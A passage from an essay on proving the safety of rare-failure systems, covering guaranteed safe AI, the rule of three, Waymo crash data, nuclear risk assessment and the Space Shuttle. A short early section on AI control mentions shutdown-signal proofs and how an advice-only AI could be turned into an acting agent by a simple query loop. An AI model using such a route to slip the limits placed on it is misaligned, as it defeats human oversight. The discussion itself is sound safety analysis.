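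The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, has funded research on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Early in 2025, one defender of the approach accepted that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said the projects ARIA and others were funding should serve as tests. The defender also pointed out that researchers had never promised major results in 2024, because they were counting on AI to get better at writing proofs and code.

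### Settling for narrower guarantees

Proponents think some smaller goals can be reached without modelling the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that could be useful soon, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop after a certain time. Verified software could also protect power grids and water supplies from attack. A sceptical commenter on the defence of guaranteed safe AI thought most of the plan was unlikely to help soon, but that better software security was worth pursuing.

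These goals are more plausible because they resemble what formal verification has already achieved. They still depend on hardware, and Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a particular machine is the one the proof describes. A factory might have made a mistake, or someone might have tampered with the circuits. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro describe hardware that would detect tampering and erase its secret keys, but people would still have to inspect the hardware or trust whoever made it.

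Narrow guarantees may also exclude much useful AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software could match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Developers would therefore keep using unverified systems for those tasks. He also thinks that restricting AI to giving advice would not last, because someone could easily write a program that repeatedly queries the AI for the best next action and carries it out.

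In the same talk as the addition example, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Narrow proofs would not satisfy that rule by themselves. For example, a proof that a chip will stop when it receives a shutdown signal does not limit the harm an AI could do before anyone sends the signal. To turn such a proof into a bound on overall risk, a developer would also need evidence that human operators would notice a problem in time.

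## Trials and operating records

A trial does not require a model of the human body or of city traffic, because it tests the technology on real people or in real traffic. If nothing goes wrong, the result puts an upper limit on the risk, and more trials without failures lower that limit.

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that *n* trials all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

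(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If *p* were any higher, the chance of seeing no harm would have been less than 1 in 20. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon whose first 40 operations went well can rule out a disaster rate above 7.5%, but can't rule out a rate of 5%.

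If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the trial has a 74% chance of showing no cases, but about 200 of the first 2 million patients to take the drug will suffer the side effect. The painkiller bromfenac went on sale in the United States in 1997 after trials in which nobody suffered serious liver injury. Its manufacturer withdrew it the next year, after several patients had died of liver failure or needed transplants.

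The rule can mislead people who use its limit as an estimate. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several risks. For example, suppose a machine with ten parts runs 3,000 times and no part fails. The rule gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each part, and adding these gives 1 in 100 for the machine. But applying the rule to the machine's own record gives 1 in 1,000.

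*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly against basing decisions on such upper limits, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends that analysts start from what they already know about the risk and consider the full range of likely values. This is good advice for choosing between treatments. If a new operation has had no deaths in 40 cases, the upper limit on its death rate is 7.5%. Doctors who compared that limit with the 2% death rate of an old operation would always choose the old one, even if the new one were safer. But an upper limit is still the right figure for judging whether the evidence rules out a danger.

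### Systems that must almost never fail

A common target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official target did not count software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when every other part had to meet a numerical target.

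By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single unit, and the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 900 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

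Programmers usually repair each fault they find instead of testing one fixed program, so Butler and Finelli examined whether the trend of improvement could show that a program had become safe enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair but on only 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slow system that receives one input a minute, it would still take 19 to 66 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use and the laxer target of one failure per billion hours.

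The faults that make a program fail most often show up first. Each repair makes the program fail less often, so the next fault takes longer to find and removing it makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults, and any of them can cause an error on the first day of use.

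Another hope was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions check each other. As with independent safety arguments, this would greatly reduce the risk if the versions' failures were unrelated. Experiments found that using several versions helps, but much less than it would if their failures were unrelated. The versions often fail together because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others too. Butler and Finelli add that experiments could not show that failures were independent at such low rates, because that would take as much testing as the original problem.

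Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how long a system is likely to last if all we know is that it has run for *t* hours without failing. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate, and before the test we considered every rate equally likely. A clean run makes high rates less credible, and averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance of surviving another *s* hours:

P(survives another *s* hours) = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

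After *t* hours without failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is exactly one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99.9% chance of lasting another hour, an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would already need to have run for a billion without failure.

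### Adding what people knew before the test

The even odds apply only to someone who starts with no other knowledge. Suppose an engineer who understands the design thinks, before any testing, that the system has an even chance of lasting *b* hours. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, *t* hours without failure raise that figure to *b* + *t*. To reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the engineer must start at 999,000. Nearly all of the engineer's confidence therefore predates the test and needs a separate justification.

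A developer's past successes do not justify much confidence in its next system. If a development method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next system will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. We also rarely know that eight earlier systems met a target of one failure in a billion hours.

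Driverless cars have a more modest target, but it is still hard to reach by testing. In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far such cars must travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

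Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, pointed out that such calculations leave out everything engineers know before the cars reach the road. But a full statistical analysis that includes this knowledge needs a probability for every possible accident rate, and nobody can honestly supply so much detail. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs much less. The engineers might say only that they are 90% confident that the design meets some goal. The method then uses whichever way of filling in the missing probabilities gives the least favourable answer.

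For a record with no failures, the worst case is easy to find. Call the highest acceptable rate *r*, the rate the design aims for *g*, and the engineers' initial confidence in the design *c*. A car that meets the goal might be far better than *g*, but the method assumes it only just meets it. A car that misses the goal might be so bad that tests would soon reveal it, so the method assumes a rate just above *r*, which is unacceptable but as hard to detect as possible. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the car is acceptable is at least

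*c* × *e*^(−*gn*) / [*c* × *e*^(−*gn*) + (1 − *c*) × *e*^(−*rn*)].

Suppose *r* is the human death rate, the design aims for a tenth of it, and *c* is 90%. The car then needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, compared with 275 million if the design is ignored. But if *c* is only 50%, it needs even more, 300 million, because the method places all the remaining probability just above the limit. This fits the conclusion of *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design supports strong expectations of safety. The calculation doesn't show whether 90% was a reasonable figure, and someone who wants the car on the road has a motive to choose a high one.

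### The record of driverless cars

Waymo reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but those miles were not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes they did not cause. One death raises the 95% limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

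The record is much better evidence about less severe crashes, because they are more common. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, released a study that its researchers had submitted to a journal. The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities, leaving out freeways.

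| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Someone injured | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
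| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo's figures are approximate. They are calculated from its crash counts, as if the human rates were known exactly. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

Comparing the two groups is difficult because companies must report even trivial contact to the federal government, while many ordinary crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and set aside those that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and decided that only 22% of the rest might qualify. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts for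 where in each city its cars drive. The two sources therefore give very different rates for injury crashes but very similar reductions, which suggests that the result does not depend much on either method.

The most recent peer-reviewed study in this series is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that intersection crashes with another vehicle that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent than among human drivers, with an interval from 76% to 98%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

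These comparisons have several weaknesses. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the more serious crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The human drivers include those who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating their average does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day, and the cities get hardly any snow. Teoh and colleagues recorded only three crashes with cyclists. That puts the rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below to 269% above, so three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do.

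The absence of deaths in the study is also weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles. At that rate, the expected number for Waymo's 50 million miles is 1.1, and the chance of seeing none is 33%.

Journalists have also checked who caused the crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* examined 45 of them, after the cars had travelled 96 million miles. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of a software error. This supports the statistics, although assigning fault takes judgment, and a cautious car can contribute to a crash by stopping where other drivers don't expect it to.

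There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. This evidence does not extend to other companies. Cruise, a competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that might have warranted a call to the police, but it did not publish enough about its mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

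### When a record stops applying

An operating record describes the system that produced it. Waymo updates its software, so its 271 million miles describe a series of systems, and the latest version may have driven only a small share of them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a program. They saw no way to be confident in a repair from operation alone except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

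Evidence about an old version is still useful after an update. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old version was safe enough and 90% confident that the update made nothing worse. They can then be at least 85% confident that the new version is safe enough, because the two doubts add up to at most 15%. This works best for small changes to well-understood parts. But the doubts add up over many updates, so if each one adds 1%, 20 updates could reduce the original 95% to 75%, unless evidence from new miles raises it again.

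The conditions can change even if the system does not. Bromfenac's label limited treatment to ten days, but most of the patients it severely harmed had taken it for longer. The crash comparisons above exclude driving on freeways, so they could not show how Waymo's cars would handle freeways. The company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. None of the cars had been in a reported incident of that kind in Phoenix, so engineers acted before the problem appeared in the crash record.

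For some systems we can't build a record of trials, because we could not recover from the first failure. In the laboratory example, the test was acceptable only if the chance of killing everyone was below 1 in 800,000. Showing this by trials alone would take 2.4 million trials without a failure. If the risk were exactly 1 in 800,000, running that many trials would have a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe. The rule of three works because a dangerous system would probably have failed during the trials, so it doesn't help when even one failure is unacceptable. Even a clean record would not be evidence of safety, because of the observer selection effect.

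### Starting small and counting near misses

Developers can begin with limited use and expand as the operating record grows, so that an early failure does less damage. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Drug trials also start with a few volunteers before expanding to thousands of patients.

How fast developers can expand operation depends on what they knew at the start. With no other knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 90% chance of lasting only another *t*/9 hours, so each stage could add just 11% to the record. But suppose the design gives engineers 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If there is a fault, one with a high failure rate would probably have caused a failure already, and one with a low rate probably won't cause one in the next stage. Even at the worst rate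 in between, the system has at least a 97% chance of lasting another *t* hours. The engineers could therefore double the total operating time at each stage with a fairly small risk each time. Strigini and two colleagues developed this approach for driverless cars in a 2022 paper, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

Near misses and minor accidents can provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 68 injury crashes for each fatal one. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 14 injury crashes would correspond to about 0.2 fatal ones, compared with the 1.1 expected at the human rate. This estimate is more informative than the absence of deaths, but the ratio may be different for software, which might avoid nearly all the common crashes and still make a rare mistake, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle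 at high speed, that is much more likely to kill someone.

Engineers can also count events that come before any crash. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's road-test records to study how often human drivers took over from the software. Such counts are useful only if the events lead to accidents. After an explosion, investigators nearly always find earlier incidents that look like warnings, but the plants that never exploded may have had just as many. To find out, investigators would have to compare the two groups, which they can do only after some accidents have happened.

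Both replies also assume that a dangerous system will show signs of trouble on a small scale. This is reasonable for cars, which have many minor crashes for every fatal one. It does not hold for the laboratory, whose smaller trials would succeed whether or not the full test was safe. If Shah is right that powerful AI will fail in milder ways first, staged use could reveal the danger in time.

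## Listing the ways to fail: reactors and the Space Shuttle

By October 1975, commercial reactors of the types used in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted its fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out a meltdown rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Regulators hoped the rate was closer to one in a million, but showing that would have taken 100 reactors running for 30,000 years without a meltdown.

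Probabilistic risk assessment avoids this problem by working from the structure of the machine. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each step, and add up the results. They reason from the set of possible outcomes, but weight each outcome by how often the parts involved fail.

An event tree starts with a fault and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the fuel cool. Each pump fails once in every 1,000 times that the reactor needs it. The tree branches at each pump, and the fuel melts only on the branch where both fail. If the failures are unrelated, the meltdown rate is

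1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million a year.

An analyst can estimate the pumps' failure rate with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. For example, a pump might fail because its motor is broken (4 times in 10,000), because a valve has stuck (5 in 10,000) or because a technician left the power off (1 in 10,000). Any of these is enough to stop the pump, so the analyst adds the probabilities to get 1 in 1,000. The analyst then does the same for every other starting fault. This takes records of how often motors, valves and technicians fail, but no record of meltdowns.

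The weak point is the assumption that the failures are unrelated. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several safeguards at once, as when a fire burns the cables of both pumps. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a common cause that disables both. The chance that both pumps fail is then 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, plus a little under 1 in a million for unrelated failures. This raises the meltdown rate about 50-fold, to about 1 in 2 million a year. If all failures were unrelated, a third identical pump would lower the rate to 1 in 100 billion a year, but if the common cause disabled all three pumps, the rate would stay at about 1 in 2 million.

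*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute in which this assumption greatly changed the estimated risk. In 1969 a government consultant warned that the system for shutting down a reactor in an emergency might fail about once in every 1,000 attempts. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance of such an accident below one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, called "nonsense". The consultant's estimate allowed for common causes of failure such as a shared manufacturing defect, which had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

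### From the worst credible accident to a list of accidents

Regulators originally tried to avoid probabilities. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked designers to plan for a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident experts considered believable. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers had to show that the emergency cooling and the containment, a strong and nearly airtight building around the reactor, would protect the public.

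This rule resembles a proof of impossibility, because if the containment holds no matter what happens inside it, nobody needs to know how often pipes break. But calling an accident "credible" is already a rough judgment about its probability. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, found the approach arbitrary. In 1967 he proposed considering a range of accidents and limiting the probability of each, with stricter limits for larger releases of radioactivity. General Electric also pointed out that the AEC's rule could miss small mishaps that led to serious accidents.

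The guarantee failed in 1966, when reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a molten core might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then "the consequence of even the worst accident was zero". Afterwards, he and his colleagues had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

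Nobody knew how unlikely a major accident was. The AEC had commissioned two estimates for an unpublished study in 1965. One was based on the short operating record and showed only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. The other combined expert judgment with failure data and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year, at least 200,000 times lower than the first estimate's upper limit. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless.

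### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. Some officials wanted a better way to regulate reactors, while others hoped to calm the public. Before he had done much of the detailed work, Rasmussen told the commissioners that a meltdown with serious health effects had a probability of about one in a million, and they approved the full study. About 60 people worked on it, and it cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator.

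The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, gave these estimates:

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel melts | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| At least 100 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

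The estimated probability of a meltdown was higher than officials had expected, but Rasmussen's team also found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. Wellock adds that seemingly minor events, such as small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures, were the main contributors to the risk, ahead of the large pipe breaks that the old rule emphasised.

The executive summary presented these results reassuringly. It compared the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident that killed 1,000 people with that of a meteorite doing so. It put the average American's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car crash. But the car figure is a base rate from more than 50,000 deaths a year, while the reactor figure was calculated for accidents that had never happened.

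These comparisons also left out people who would die of cancer years later. The same summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly within a few decades. If that rate lasted thirty years, about 5,000 people would die. According to the summary, similar long-term figures were not available for the other hazards. But leaving out delayed deaths makes reactors look safer by comparison, because radiation causes many more of them than plane crashes do.

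### What the reviewers accepted and rejected

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and called the study a substantial advance. But they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that it greatly understated the uncertainty, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of 5.

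A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why the errors were so hard to balance. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The reviewers thought the study handled such common-cause failures poorly, which makes the calculated risk too low. But the operators improvised another way to keep the reactor cool, and the study gave no credit for that kind of ingenuity, an omission that pushes the calculated risk too high.

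Understating the uncertainty can also lead to understating the expected risk. The study reported medians, so the true rate was as likely to be above each figure as below it. But the rule that compares *p* × *L* with *B* uses the average of the possible rates, which a few very high possibilities can raise far above the median. Suppose the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, which results when many errors multiply together. If there is a 90% chance that the true rate is within a factor of 5 of a median of 1 in 20,000, the average is about 1 in 12,000. If the factor is 30, the average is about 1 in 2,400 with the same median.

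The reviewers also considered whether the analysts might have missed an important sequence. The analysts had acknowledged that nobody can prove such a list is complete. Some reviewers thought missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because nobody had found an important new one in the three years after publication. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the meltdown rate was well below the limit set by operating experience.

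In January 1979 Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But the commission supported wider use of the method, and told its staff they could use the probabilities to compare designs as long as they took the criticisms into account.

### Three Mile Island

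Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators believed that the valve had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours. They also cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped.

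The accident supported some of WASH-1400's most important findings. A small leak and human error had melted the core without the large pipe break that designers had worried about, and the accident did little harm outside the plant. Pigford, a member of the commission, noted in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that analysts had predicted this type of accident. Less than a year before it happened, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect WASH-1400's findings about small leaks and human error.

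The accident is weaker evidence about the study's figure of 1 in 20,000. American reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years, so at that rate the chance of a meltdown by then was 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, the chance was about 10%. This suggests that the figure was too low, but one accident is not enough to estimate by how much. Rasmussen's team had also examined only two plants in detail, and neither had a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island.

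Three Mile Island also undermined the practice of dismissing the worst accidents as incredible. The AEC had left them out of environmental reviews because it considered them too improbable to matter. The NRC cited Three Mile Island when it revised that policy in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*.

### Counting the melted cores

The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, roughly a quarter of them in the United States, which is enough to compare the predictions with the record. Three accidents have melted a large part of a power reactor's core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted.

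| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| US accidents since Three Mile Island | 0 | 4,500 | Below 1 in 1,500 (95% limit) |

The figures leave out smaller accidents in which only a few fuel elements melted, as at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including those would raise the worldwide rates.

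At an accident rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The worldwide record therefore suggests a higher rate but doesn't rule this one out. At 1 in 100,000, a typical claim for newer designs, the chance would be about 0.1%. But nobody claimed a rate that low for the Soviet reactors of the 1970s.

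People disagree about whether it is fair to pool such different reactors. It is reasonable to leave Chernobyl out of a forecast for American reactors, because its design could gain power as it lost cooling water and had no Western-style containment. Leaving out Fukushima is harder to justify, because its reactors were of an American design and the accident was a common-cause failure, in which a tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once. An analyst who removes every accident because engineers have since corrected its cause will always end up with a record of no accidents, however often new causes appear.

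The physicist Suvrat Raju compared the industry's predictions with the accident record in a 2016 paper, *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*. He concluded that the record ruled out the predictions with very high confidence, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety between regions and periods. However, many calculations cover only faults that begin inside the plant. The worldwide record can't refute such a narrow claim, but it does show that the resulting figure leaves out part of the total risk.

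Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette got more data by including less severe accidents. Their *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017) covers 175 nuclear accidents and incidents, some of them at facilities other than power reactors. Accidents costing more than $20 million had become less frequent, especially after Chernobyl. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events, so an average that leaves out the rarest accidents could miss most of the damage. The paper estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, without accounting for any safety improvements made in response to Fukushima.

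### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

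Part of the disagreement was about the reference class. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as the Shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The safety officer at the launch site thought this rate was too pessimistic because it included failures of new rockets. He estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 50 for mature rockets, or perhaps 1 in 100 with exceptional care. NASA officials argued that the record did not apply to a spacecraft carrying people, whose probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

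Managers had also treated earlier damage as a sign of safety. Hot gas had worn away some of the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to wear at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam under normal traffic, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed.

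The Shuttle flew 135 times. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia*, with another seven people, on the 113th, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. This record fits the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 but not the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, NASA would have had a 39% chance of losing at least two shuttles. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

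Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used what they had learned about the spacecraft to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. They estimated it at about 1 in 10 for the first flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the 24 flights before *Challenger* would have had about an 8% chance of all succeeding. So the early crews were lucky or the new estimate is somewhat too high. Those 24 successes alone could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8.

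### Finding weak points

Missing accident sequences are the most serious problem with using these calculations to show that a machine is safe. Each omission makes the calculated risk too low, as does underestimating the likelihood of a listed failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, argued that risk studies assumed plants had no design faults, suffered no damage from ageing and always followed the safety rules, although more than a thousand violations were reported each year. Better data can correct some of these assumptions, but an analyst has no failure rate for a design fault that nobody has discovered.

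Multiplying several small probabilities makes this worse, because the result can be extremely small and still look like a measurement. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that included failures analysts understood less well at the time of WASH-1400, such as leaks from the seals of cooling pumps. The study recommended caution with any core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of the remaining uncertainties. As with argument error, the chance that the analysts missed an accident sequence can easily outweigh a very low calculated rate.

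Defenders reply that the method is mainly useful for finding weak points. This use requires less accuracy, because some errors don't affect a comparison. Suppose one accident sequence has a calculated rate of 1 in 100,000 and another 1 in a million. If both figures are ten times too low, engineers should still fix the first sequence first. The ranking could be wrong if the errors differ, for example if the analysts overlooked a fire that affects only the second sequence. But fixing the first would still reduce the risk, whereas relying on an incorrect total could lead someone to approve a dangerous machine.

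In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the thousands of tiles that protected the Space Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, so NASA could reduce most of that risk by concentrating on a small part of the surface. They also warned about insulation falling from the external fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of that insulation destroyed *Columbia* by making a hole in the carbon panels on the front edge of a wing. Their study of the tiles did not cover those panels, so it missed this sequence of events even though it had identified falling insulation as a danger.

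The defenders have a strong case for using risk assessment to find weak points. WASH-1400 drew attention to small leaks before Three Mile Island, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. But the method can't show that no weak points are left. To judge whether a machine is safe enough, people still need to estimate the total risk, including how much an accident sequence missing from the list could add.

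### How American reactor rules use it in 2026

American regulators generally use these calculations alongside older safety requirements. For example, guidance that the NRC first issued in 1998 let the operator of an existing plant seek approval for a change if the calculated increase in the core-damage rate was very small, generally below one in a million a year. The plant still had to keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, which provide some defence against accident sequences that the analysts missed.

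Risk assessment also became more important in licensing new reactors, but the main rules remained prescriptive and focused on water-cooled designs, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Congress directed the NRC to write a new rule, and the result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. It is "risk-informed", so risk calculations help to decide which hazards and equipment need the most attention, along with engineering judgment and safety margins. It is also "performance-based", so it puts more emphasis on what a plant must achieve and less on the equipment it must use.

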